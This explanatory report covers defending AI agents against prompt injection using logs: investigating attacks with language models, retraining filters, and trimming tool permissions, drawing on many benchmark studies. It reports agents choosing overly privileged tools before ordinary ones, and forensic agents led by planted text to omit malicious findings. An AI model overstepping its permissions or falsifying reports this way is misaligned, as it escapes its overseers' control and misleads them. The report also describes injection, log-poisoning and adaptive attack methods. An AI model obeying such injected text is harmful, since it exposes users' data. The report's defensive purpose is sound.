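Investigators rarely know everything that happened in a real incident, so they can't use real incidents to measure how often a model misses something. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuditBench, a test with known answers. It has 51 scenarios, 25 recorded on the researchers' own virtual machines and 26 taken from a public dataset. The logs come from Windows and Linux and record events such as a program opening a file. They aren't agent logs and contain no user requests or tool calls.

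The benchmark tested five models from 2025 on four tasks: deciding whether an alert was a real attack, finding data theft, finding changes that would let an attacker return (persistence), and finding connections that could give an attacker control of other machines (lateral movement). This table adds up the results from both parts of the benchmark. In the last three columns, the first number is how many attacks the model found and the second is how many false reports it made.

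| Model | Alerts: attacks recognised, of 10 | Alerts: harmless log segments flagged | Data theft, of 7 | Persistence, of 9 | Lateral movement, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 | 9% | 7 / 3 | 5 / 3 | 2 / 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 7% | 5 / 4 | 7 / 8 | 5 / 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 81% | 7 / 37 | 8 / 42 | 11 / 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 80% | 7 / 18 | 7 / 25 | 12 / 41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 | 14% | 3 / 5 | 4 / 18 | 5 / 19 |

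GPT-5 did well on data theft, the task closest to the inbox example, but it found only two of the 24 cases of lateral movement. An investigator who relied on it to trace an intruder from machine to machine would miss most of the attack. The two Gemini models had perfect scores on alerts, but these mean little because the models also flagged about 80% of the harmless segments.

Anand and colleagues examined 19 false alarms that at least four of the models shared. In 18 of them, the models had relied heavily on the names of files, programs or scheduled tasks, such as "clear_logs", the name of a harmless task. In 17, they had treated an ordinary sequence of events as suspicious. Most other false alarms came from only one or two models. Requiring several models to agree might therefore remove many of them, but the researchers didn't test this or measure how many real attacks it would miss.

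Newer models may well do better. Agent logs that include the user's request could also be easier to judge, because the reader wouldn't have to guess an action's purpose from a file name. But finding the cause of a failure in an agent log has proved hard. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of multi-agent failures on which the best of three early methods identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases.

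Investigators can condense or filter a log before reviewing it. One three-minute Windows recording in AuditBench had 1.78 million lines, which standard software condensed into 3,189 records of which program acted on what. Anthropic's first-stage search left only about 2% of its transcripts for Claude to review. In the inbox example, a plain search for the outside address finds entries 2, 5 and 6 without using a model. Such a search works best when the log has separate fields. Shah and Kathrotia report that in tests of Agent Flight Recorder, queries on structured records were more precise than text searches of unstructured logs for some kinds of question.

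### Injected text in the log

If an investigator uses a model to read the inbox log, the model will also read the stranger's email, because entries 1 and 4 contain it. The instruction that hijacked the assistant could then mislead the investigator's model too. This can happen even if a filter stopped the original attack, as long as the log keeps the blocked text.

Researchers demonstrated this at the security conference DEF CON in August 2026. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes tests with records from the monitoring and security services Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry. In one test, Cloudflare had blocked a hostile request but kept its text in a log, which an AI agent later read while investigating. The tests led agents towards unauthorised changes that were supposed to fix a problem. These laboratory tests show that the attack is possible,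 but not how often it happens. PointGuard AI, which sells AI security products, adds that the agents' legitimate permissions made the attacks more damaging.

Shah and Kathrotia cite similar research on agents that manage computer systems. Attackers planted misleading entries in the monitoring data and got the agents to compromise the systems they were managing. Cleaning the data before the agents read it blocked these attacks without hurting normal performance. It may not block attackers who adapt to the cleaning, given how poorly filters in front of agents have fared against adaptive attacks.

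Giving the reading model no tools that can change anything would limit the damage, but the model could still produce a false account. Slides from a 2026 talk at Black Hat, another security conference, describe demonstrations in which text planted in the evidence got AI forensic agents to omit malicious items from their findings. Omissions are hard to notice in a long report. In the inbox example, the investigator could use ordinary software to list every send call and compare the list with the model's account. If the model had left out entry 2, the comparison would show it, because the software doesn't follow instructions in the emails.

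## Retraining filters on logged attacks

The investigation of the inbox attack leaves the company with a copy of the stranger's email and proof that its filter let the email through. The company can use both to improve the filter. One turn of the cycle goes like this:

1. Somebody finds an attack in the log, or a near miss, such as a send call that a fixed rule blocked at the last moment.
2. A reviewer labels the email and keeps its context: the user's request, the tool that returned the email and what the agent did next.
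3. Developers add some of the labelled attacks to the training data and hold others back for testing.
4. They retrain the filter.
5. They reset the threshold on harmless traffic from the log, because retraining changes the scores.
6. Fresh attackers, either people or programs, try to get past the new filter. Anything that works goes back to step 2.

Near-copies of one email should go on the same side of the split in step 3. Otherwise the test mostly measures whether the filter remembers its training data. Duplicates are common when attackers make repeated attempts. Fewer than half of the 461,640 submissions to *LLMail-Inject* were unique, and the paper suggests splitting the data by team and by phase.

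*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* describes a classifier that missed 278 of 811 attacks. In repeated runs, every miss belonged to a type of attack that was absent from the training data. Adding 24 examples of the missing types raised the classifier's accuracy from about 75% to 96.5%, and further examples made no real difference. The test attacks were of the same types as the added examples, so the result shows that a filter can learn a known type of attack from a few examples, but not how well it would detect a new type.

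Labelling logged messages can be harder than retraining a filter on them. *LLMail-Inject* used a language model to label about 138,000 emails from the contest's first phase that hadn't triggered the assistant's email tool. The model labelled 76% as attacks and 7% as harmless, and couldn't classify the other 17%. These emails all came from contestants, some of whom were only testing how the filters reacted. Someone reviewing real mail would have less reason to suspect any given message.

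### What real traffic adds

In a public dataset, the attacks and the harmless texts often come from different sources, so a filter can score well by learning to distinguish the sources. A log contains both in the same format, from the same tools. It also contains the filter's false alarms, which are harmless texts similar enough to attacks that the filter flagged them.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) measures how much such look-alikes matter. Standard probes had an AUC of nearly 1.00 in the usual test, but a median AUC of 0.87 for ranking attacks above harmless look-alikes matched to them. A better classifier raised this to 0.92, and training with matched look-alikes raised it to 0.98.

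The gain in attacks stopped was smaller. The final probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard probe, and sent about as many tool results for a second check. Most of this gain came from the better classifier, which caught 91% without the look-alikes. Adding the look-alikes lowered detection somewhat in applications that the probe hadn't seen in training, which is a reason to collect them from the application that the filter will protect.

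Logs also show what happened after the agent read an attack. Developers can give more weight to attacks that led to a harmful tool call and see the failed attempts that came before a successful one.

### Thresholds from logged traffic

A threshold set on one kind of harmless text can give far too many false alarms on another. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this on detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal signals, much as probes look for injections. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection of instructions, then measured the false-positive rate on prompts that real users had typed.

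One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the real users' prompts, depending on which of four language models it monitored. Other detectors had the same problem, and on a second collection of real prompts, the share flagged exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

Resetting MTK's threshold on real users' prompts cut its false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also lowered the average share of attacks caught, for example from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2. Much of the original detection rate had depended on flagging too much harmless text. When false positives were limited to 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. The attacks were fixed jailbreaks rather than injections, so these percentages may not hold for an email filter, but an email filter's threshold also depends on the harmless data used to set it.

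Logged traffic is also plentiful, which matters when the target rate is low. Suppose a filter raises no false alarms on *n* independent harmless items. If its true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Zero false alarms on 300 harmless items therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. Claiming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 items with no false alarms, or about 4,750 with one. About 31,500 items with no false alarms would be needed to show the rate of one in 10,500 from the earlier example.

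The items must be independent and absent from the filter's training data. Three thousand copies of a newsletter, for example, are closer to one independent item than to 3,000. The bound also applies only to traffic like the sample, so developers need to recheck the threshold when the company connects a new tool or starts receiving a different kind of mail.

### Old attacks and new ones

Training on past attacks has protected poorly against new ones. Most of the evidence comes from language models that developers trained to ignore injections, but a filter trained on a fixed list of attacks has the same problem. For one such model, Meta SecAlign, its developers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's static attacks, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with their search attack. *LLMail-Inject* replayed its participants' attacks on Meta SecAlign without adapting them, and 32% succeeded.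 StruQ did no better than SecAlign. An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning beat it in every case that Nasr and colleagues tested.

As with image classifiers, training filters on a fixed set of attacks wasn't enough to stop adaptive attacks. A log is also a fixed set at the time of training, and it gains new attacks only after someone has used them.

New examples can also make a filter worse at detecting other attacks. MTK scores a prompt by comparing it with 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious ones with examples of a single family of jailbreaks, then reset the threshold to keep the false-positive rate at about 5%. On Llama-3, MTK's detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while its average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of the targeted family fell from 43.8%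 to 32.4%, and the average for the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Replacing the same 200 prompts with ordinary malicious ones lowered that average only to 41.7%, so most of the drop came from the jailbreak examples. A retrained filter therefore needs testing on every kind of attack that the old one could catch.

### Putting attackers in the loop

Developers can generate attacks themselves instead of waiting for them to appear in the log. They run an automated attacker against the current model, train on the attacks that succeed, and start again. *PIPETTE* (2026) calls this common practice in industry and research, although the generated attacks tend to be repetitive.

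*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google did this for Gemini 2.5. Google's automated attackers produced thousands of injections that worked in simulated conversations. Google paired each with a response that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked, then trained the model on the pairs. The training data included attacks that misused an email tool but none that misused the calendar tool, which Google kept for testing. The table shows how often new attacks that Google developed against each model succeeded in stealing a passport number, with no outside filter.

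| Attack | Tool misused | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (ordinary language) | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Actor-Critic (ordinary language) | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Beam Search (random tokens) | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| TAP | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

Google reports that the average attack success rate fell by about 47%. This means percentage points, since the table shows a drop from 89% to 42%. Random-token attacks almost stopped working, even with the calendar tool. The success rate of the strongest attack in ordinary language fell by nearly half with the email tool but very little with the calendar tool, so the protection against it didn't carry over well.

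Google also ran 1,799 prompts with old attacks, developed against Gemini 2.0, on both models. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without the new attacks. A company that tested a retrained filter only on its logged attacks would likewise overestimate the filter's robustness.

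Adding a warning to the prompt not to reveal private information cut the rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. But the same warning had already cut the rate on Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%, so retraining contributed little to that result. The warning may also be impractical in a real assistant because users sometimes want to share private information.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was later the most vulnerable model in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Gemini 3.7 Flash has since done fairly well on Gray Swan's benchmark, but we can't tell from that result how much additional rounds of training helped.

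OpenAI runs a similar loop for the agent in its Atlas browser. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), an attacking model tests injections on a simulated copy of the agent and can read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks that work and uses records of those attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. OpenAI says it can also feed in techniques it sees real attackers use, which is the part of the process closest to learning from logs. It gave no success rates from before or after training. Six months later, Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reported that the security firm LayerX had bypassed the guardrails of several AI browsers, including Atlas.

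OpenAI published figures in July 2026, after training a much stronger attacker called GPT-Red. GPT-Red trained against a varied group of models that were learning to defend themselves at the same time, so each side kept facing harder opponents. OpenAI didn't rely on existing attacks because collections from human testers and real use are small, and a model quickly overfits to the patterns in them (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). In a copy of Dziemian and colleagues' competition, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

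OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement of the same work, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier on its hardest direct-injection benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, with no loss of general ability. This is the strongest published evidence that repeated training against an attacker can work. But GPT-Red also generated the attacks used in training, so the 0.05% may be a poor guide to how the model would do against other attackers. That figure also covers only direct injections. On several indirect benchmarks, the model resisted more than 97% of attacks, a rate similar to GPT-6 Sol's in October.

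Attackers can also keep training. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), an attacking model trained on a different target succeeded against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 in 14.2% of single attempts. After further training against Muse Spark, it succeeded in 61.9%. The improvement carried over to version 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to injections. If every cycle is tested with the same attacker, a falling success rate may only mean that the defence has learned to block that attacker's particular methods.

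### The missing study

Google's and OpenAI's figures are for the models that run agents, and there is less public evidence about filters. OpenAI says the UK AI Security Institute sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to focused training of its classifiers, but its account doesn't include detection rates for injections before and after that training.

No public study seems to measure whether retraining a filter on production logs helps it withstand new attacks. The closest evidence comes from the second phase of *LLMail-Inject*, where the updated text classifier caught 67.8% of the first phase's working attacks but only 48.7% of the second's. It beat the original classifier by six to seven percentage points on both sets, but the new attacks lowered the detection rate by more than the update raised it. The organisers don't say whether Microsoft trained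 the update on attacks from the challenge.

The probes did better in the second phase without any new training examples. The Phi-4 probe caught 88.1% of working attacks from the first phase and 99.8% from the second. Changing the kind of filter may therefore help more than retraining a weak one.

### Missing labels and planted examples

Attacks in a log are labelled only if the filter or a person noticed them, and these are mostly the ones the filter can already catch. Suppose a filter catches 600 of 1,000 attacks, and staff later find 40 of the 400 it missed. Measured on the 640 labelled attacks, the filter's detection rate is 94%, although its true rate is 60%. The other 360 attacks are still in the log, unlabelled. If developers treat unlabelled traffic as harmless, they will train the new filter to let those attacks through.

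Unnoticed attacks can also distort the threshold. If a sample labeled harmless contains one attack with a high score, a developer who allows no false alarms will set the threshold above that score. Reviewing a random sample by hand would seldom fix this, because at a rate of one injection per 10,000 items, a sample of 3,000 contains only 0.3 injections on average. Searching for suspicious actions, such as mail to an address the user never mentioned, should find more.

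Attackers can also add misleading examples, since anyone who can email the assistant can put text in its log. They might try to get an attack labelled as harmless, or ordinary business language labelled as an attack. Using a language model to label the entries adds to the risk. In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), false claims of authority planted in log entries got GPT-4o-mini to classify 68% of malicious entries as harmless, and a more structured prompt reduced this to 15%. Nasr and colleagues include defences against poisoned training data in their list of methods that looked sound until researchers attacked them properly.

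Companies can limit the damage by capping how many training examples come from any one sender and having a person confirm labels that would change the filter's behaviour. They can also keep a separate test set that contains nothing from the log, so that a planted example can't corrupt both the filter and the test meant to detect that corruption. All of this assumes the company is allowed to reuse its users' mail for training.

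## Setting tool permissions from logged use

A company can also use the log without retraining anything, by removing permissions that the agent doesn't use. If the assistant in the inbox example can't send mail while it summarises, the private messages will stay in the mailbox even if the stranger's email fools both the filter and the model, because the harness enforces the rule whatever the model has read.

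Software often has far more access than it uses. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis, which found that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Its example for agents is a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. In one reported case, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token limited to reading the one repository would have prevented this, but the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access.

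Permissions are harder to set for an agent than for an ordinary app. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that a phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, whereas the permissions an agent needs depend on what the user has just typed.

### From a log to a rule

A log that includes users' requests and the arguments of tool calls shows what the agent does for each kind of task. Developers can turn it into a policy in five steps:

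1. Group past sessions by what the user asked for, and count the tools and kinds of arguments in each group.
2. Remove known attacks from the counts and propose a rule that allows the rest.
3. Replay the rule on sessions that weren't used to write it.
4. Count the legitimate calls that it would have blocked, and adjust it if there are too many.
5. Enforce the rule, and give the agent a way to ask for more.

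Suppose the company has 2,000 sessions from March in which users asked for a summary of their mail. The counts might look like this.

| Tool call | Times in March |
|---|---|
| Read unread mail | 2,140 |
| Search mail | 310 |
| Send mail to the user's own address | 64 |
| Send mail to anyone else | 1 |
| Delete mail | 0 |

The only message sent to anyone but the user is the attack. If it stayed in the log, the new rule might list the stranger's address as a normal recipient. With it removed, the developers propose that, while summarizing, the assistant may read and search mail and write to the user's own address, but must ask before doing anything else.

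The developers then replay the rule on 2,000 sessions from April. It would have stopped six legitimate calls, in all of which the user had asked the assistant to send a summary to a named colleague. A replay on the March sessions would have found no problem, because the developers wrote the rule to fit those sessions. They can add an exception for recipients named in the user's request and test the new rule on sessions from May.

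If the May replay covers 2,000 independent sessions and blocks no legitimate calls, the 3/*n* bound from the previous section puts the true rate of wrongly interrupted sessions below about 0.15%. But a replay can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. It might have found an allowed way to finish the task, or given up.

### Tools that the log misses

A tool with no recorded uses may still be necessary. If uses arrive at random, once every *m* days on average, the chance that a log covering *T* days contains none is

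P(no uses) = e^(−T/m)

If an agent needs a tool once every 60 days on average, a 30-day log has about a 61% chance (e^(−0.5)) of missing it, so a rule that allowed only logged tools would probably remove it. The log would have to cover about 180 days, three times the average gap between uses, to bring that chance below 5%.

Pooling users helps if they have similar needs. Ten people who each need the tool once in 60 days would use it five times in 30 days on average, and the chance of seeing no uses falls to 0.7%. The formula doesn't apply to seasonal tools. If the company files a tax return every April, a log from May to March won't contain any calls to the filing tool.

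Requiring approval for such a tool is safer than removing it. If the log was misleading, someone will have to answer about one approval request every 60 days.

### Permissions used without need

Call counts show which tools the agent used, and these may be more powerful than it needed. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. For example, an agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database. Ordinary tools sometimes failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection.

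Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool too early, before trying all the ordinary ones, in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B and below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors often triggered the switch to a powerful tool. GPT-5.2 used one too early in 53 scenarios, but it started with one in only five of them.

A policy copied from such an agent's log would keep the database tool because the agent had used it. To find unneeded permissions, developers have to rerun tasks without them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes SkillScope, a system that replays tasks to check whether an agent's actions exceed what the task requires.

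Developers can also try to change the agent's choices. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the 544 scenarios with a note on each tool stating its privilege level. This cut premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, however, the note alone mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the agent had tried every ordinary tool once. The note worked better with an instruction to use the least privilege. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

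Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to avoid excess access, which reduced the share of runs where it overstepped from 4.56% to 0.79%. They say the training doesn't replace permission checks. An agent that usually chooses the weaker tool can still be hijacked into choosing the stronger one.

### Who answers when the agent asks

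Requiring approval protects the user only if someone refuses the bad requests. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a vendor's figure that users of one coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts. Rules set in advance might seem better, because users can write them calmly and reuse them.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing,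 deleting, and reading private information.

| Who decided | Excess actions blocked | Prompts per person | Excess actions approved when the user was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Model first, then user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| User's own rules, then user | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The group that set its own rules blocked the fewest excess actions. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent tried to act. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 when asked. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 excess actions without asking the user.

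The study doesn't explain why this group approved so much more. Yan later recruited some people for this group alone, so its members weren't all assigned at random, and the difference from the group with the model wasn't reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The excess actions also came from the assistant without an attacker's involvement, and users might react differently to mail addressed to a stranger. Still, the results are a reason to choose "never" over "ask" for anything a task plainly doesn't need, such as deleting mail during a summary.

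Letting a model decide whether to approve an action can be worse. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that the permission checkers in three widely used coding agents wrongly approved 54% to 93% of actions outside the user's request.

Approvals can also widen permissions again after they have been cut. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 systems and papers, found that few let users edit or revoke a permission after granting it. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends temporary credentials that expire automatically. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa go further, proposing a design in which extra access would expire, the agent would face growing penalties for repeated requests, and persistent legitimate demand would prompt the owner to consider changing the basic policy.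 They haven't tested it yet.

### Three systems that enforce narrower permissions

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the user's request and writes a new policy for each task, with rules such as "allow a mail search only for this sender". Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the rules and blocks whatever they don't allow.

The agent may learn during the task that it needs another tool, so the model can propose a new policy. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent accepts a new policy P′ automatically only if

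A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy must not allow anything that the old one didn't, unless the change is approved. A solver, which is a program that checks logical formulas, determines whether the new policy is wider. An injection that fools the policy-writing model therefore can't widen the agent's permissions unnoticed.

With GPT-4o as the agent's model, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On the ASB benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many user tasks as before. The initial policy alone cut the success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Only 6% of the later updates widened permissions, and the software approved all of these to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies instead, no attack succeeded.

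*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) works with the permissions that services such as Gmail and Slack already define. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers it. The user approves any new ones, and MiniScope blocks calls outside the approved set. MiniScope also holds the user's credentials, so a hijacked agent can't take them.

Zhu and colleagues measured how small the permission sets were, how much time the system added and how often it had to ask for confirmation. They did not measure attack success. The system added 1% to 7% to running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation in 18% to 60% of cases, depending on the type of user. When language models chose the permissions instead, commercial models found the smallest set 70% to 83% of the time, and open models did so 20% to 34% of the time.

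The "smallest" set of permissions for a task can be ambiguous. An assistant might find a meeting time by reading either the calendar or the mailbox, and neither permission includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope picks one set using a cost model and doesn't discuss whether another would be equally good.

Agent-Sentry, from Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, is the closest of the three to the March example because it learns from records of earlier runs. It checks each call that would change something in up to three stages:

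1. A classifier looks at the order of the calls and the source of each argument, without reading the text of any email or file. It allows the call, blocks it or marks it as unclear.
2. For unclear calls, the software compares sensitive arguments, such as recipients and account numbers, with the values and sources it has on record, and allows the call if they pass.
3. A language model judges the remaining calls using the user's request and short excerpts of the outside text.

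Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4% of harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks on its developers' own benchmark. Many of the benchmark's tasks were paraphrases of one another, so the test runs may have resembled the training runs. When trained on that benchmark and tested on the original tasks from AgentDojo and a similar test, AgentDyn, it still blocked 91% to 95% of attacks but allowed only 64% to 79% of harmless runs, depending on the version. It treated new sequences of tools as abnormal, as it would a rarely used tool.

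The paper's headline figures are better, with 95.1% of harmless runs allowed and 94.3% of attacks blocked. But the developers fitted and tested that version on the same runs, much like replaying the March rule on the March sessions. They argue that this gives their system the same knowledge of the environment that competing systems get through their policies.

### The right tool with the wrong recipient

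Permissions can't prevent every misuse of a tool that the task requires. If the user asks the assistant to email a report to a colleague, the assistant must be able to send mail, and an injection may get it to send the report to someone else. MiniScope doesn't prevent this, because its permission to send mail covers any recipient. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

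A rule on arguments can limit the recipients, for example to the user's contacts. This would stop mail to the stranger's address, but a contact can also be the wrong recipient. In one AgentDojo case that Sequeira and Iqbal describe, the user asks the agent to delete a calendar event, and an injection tells it to email a woman named Lily. Other users' tasks legitimately involve emailing Lily. A single recipient list for the whole agent must either include her and allow the attack, or exclude her and break those tasks.

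Tracking where a value came from helps here. Lily's address came from a tool result and the user hadn't asked for any email, so Agent-Sentry's first two stages found the call unclear and the judge blocked it. But users often tell an agent to take a value from outside text, as in "pay the bill in this file". The account number then comes from an untrusted file whether the payment is legitimate or malicious. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that their judge won't reliably catch a realistic fake invoice.

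CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates the agent's plan from everything the agent reads. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one language model receives the user's request but no outside content, and writes a short program for the task. A second model reads the emails or files and extracts values from them, but it can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks those labels against a policy before each tool call.

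For a mail summary, the program would read the messages, have the second model summarise them and show the result. It would contain no step that sends mail, and a stranger's email couldn't add one. If the user asked to send a report to an address in one of the emails, the program would contain a step that sends mail, but the policy could block it if the owner of that address wasn't allowed to read the report.

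The program may also contain branches that depend on outside text. If the user says to send a reminder when an invoice is overdue, a false statement in an email could trigger the reminder. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, calls this branch steering. The attacker can select a branch that is already in the program but can't add a new one. An email could also distort the summary itself without causing a forbidden call.

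### Comparing the policies

Sequeira and Iqbal compared Agent-Sentry with Progent and CaMeL on the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks.

| System | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, trained classifier | 69.1% | 91.2% | 4.3 |
| Agent-Sentry, simpler rules | 87.1% | 93.2% | 5.5 |
| Progent, one policy per agent | 93.7% | 88.4% | 4.3 |
| CaMeL | 31.0% | 99.3% | 26.6 |

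The Agent-Sentry rows show results on runs held out from training. CaMeL blocked nearly every attack but also stopped more than two-thirds of the harmless runs. Progent blocked a smaller share of attacks than in its developers' tests, probably in part because it had one fixed policy for each agent instead of a new one for each task. On Agent-Sentry's own benchmark, the fixed policies blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of harmless runs. The comparison included only 126 harmless runs across seven agents, and one competitor's developers ran it.

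The systems also differ in where their policies come from, and so in how they fail:

- People can write rules by hand, including firm limits that no task should override. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls this error-prone, and somebody has to update the rules when tools change.
- A model can generate rules for each task, as in Progent. These rules fit the task closely but depend on how the model interprets the request. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) reports that a similar system, PAuth, allowed every harmless task and blocked every malicious call in its tests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that dividing up a task can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may request more access than the user intended.
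- Software can learn rules from logs, as Agent-Sentry does. Nobody has to write them, but they carry over the log's gaps, its unnoticed attacks and the agent's habit of using more privilege than necessary.

A company can combine these approaches. Progent, for example, can apply hand-written limits that its generated rules can't loosen.

Little evidence shows how well any of these policies work against adaptive attackers. Sequeira and Iqbal tested Agent-Sentry against three fixed styles of injection, and it blocked 91% to 92% of each. Rewording alone shouldn't get an injection past the first stage, which doesn't read the text. But that stage relies on the agent's own model to label where each argument came from, and an attacker may be able to influence the labels. The software checks the labels against the stored text, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

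Progent's developers ran an adaptive attack to test what happens when users make mistakes, such as approving a policy that is too broad. They report that Progent still substantially reduced the attack success rate.

An attacker who can't get past a fixed rule can look for harmful calls that the rule allows. Zhang and colleagues' refund cases come closest to testing this, and rules on tool calls barely helped there. Those attacks were also fixed in advance, so an attacker who could study the policy and try again might do better.

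## What logging costs and whose data it exposes

To investigate attacks, retrain filters and trim permissions, companies need detailed records of what their agents did. These records cost money to store, slow the agent slightly, and take engineering work to set up and further work to review. They also contain private information, much of it about people who never used the agent.

### Storage and review

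Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each make 500 tool calls a day, and an average log entry takes up 20 kilobytes, including the call's arguments and result. The log grows by

1,000 × 500 × 20 kB = 10 GB a day

If the company keeps entries for 180 days, it will hold 1.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

The total depends mostly on what each entry contains. Shah and Kathrotia measured records that hold identifiers, hashes and labels, and that link to the content instead of including it. Their records of agents' actions averaged 711 bytes. Screenshots are much larger. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that archiving them takes hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes per thousand steps. The table assumes 500 kilobytes per screenshot and, for illustration, a round storage price of two cents per gigabyte per month.

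| What each entry holds | Added per day | Held after 180 days | Storage per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, hashes and labels | 0.36 GB | 64 GB | about $1 |
| Full arguments and results | 10 GB | 1.8 TB | $36 |
| A screenshot | 250 GB | 45 TB | $900 |

Having a model read the log costs far more. Text averages about four bytes per token, so 10 gigabytes is about 2.5 billion tokens. If a model costs $1 per million tokens of input, reading each day's entries once costs $2,500, or $75,000 a month. In general, a gigabyte holds about 250 million tokens, so

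cost of reading once / cost of storing = 250·p / (s·m)

Here *p* is the model's price per million tokens, *s* is the price of storing a gigabyte for a month, and *m* is the number of months the company keeps the log. With the prices above and six months of storage, reading the log costs about 2,000 times as much as storing it. Prices vary, but even at ten cents per million tokens, reading would cost about 200 times as much. A searchable database costs more than plain storage, but even a tenfold increase would bring the storage bill to only $360 a month.

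Reading logs is expensive in practice too. METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of AI. At $36 a month, that would pay to store the example company's log for more than 900 years.

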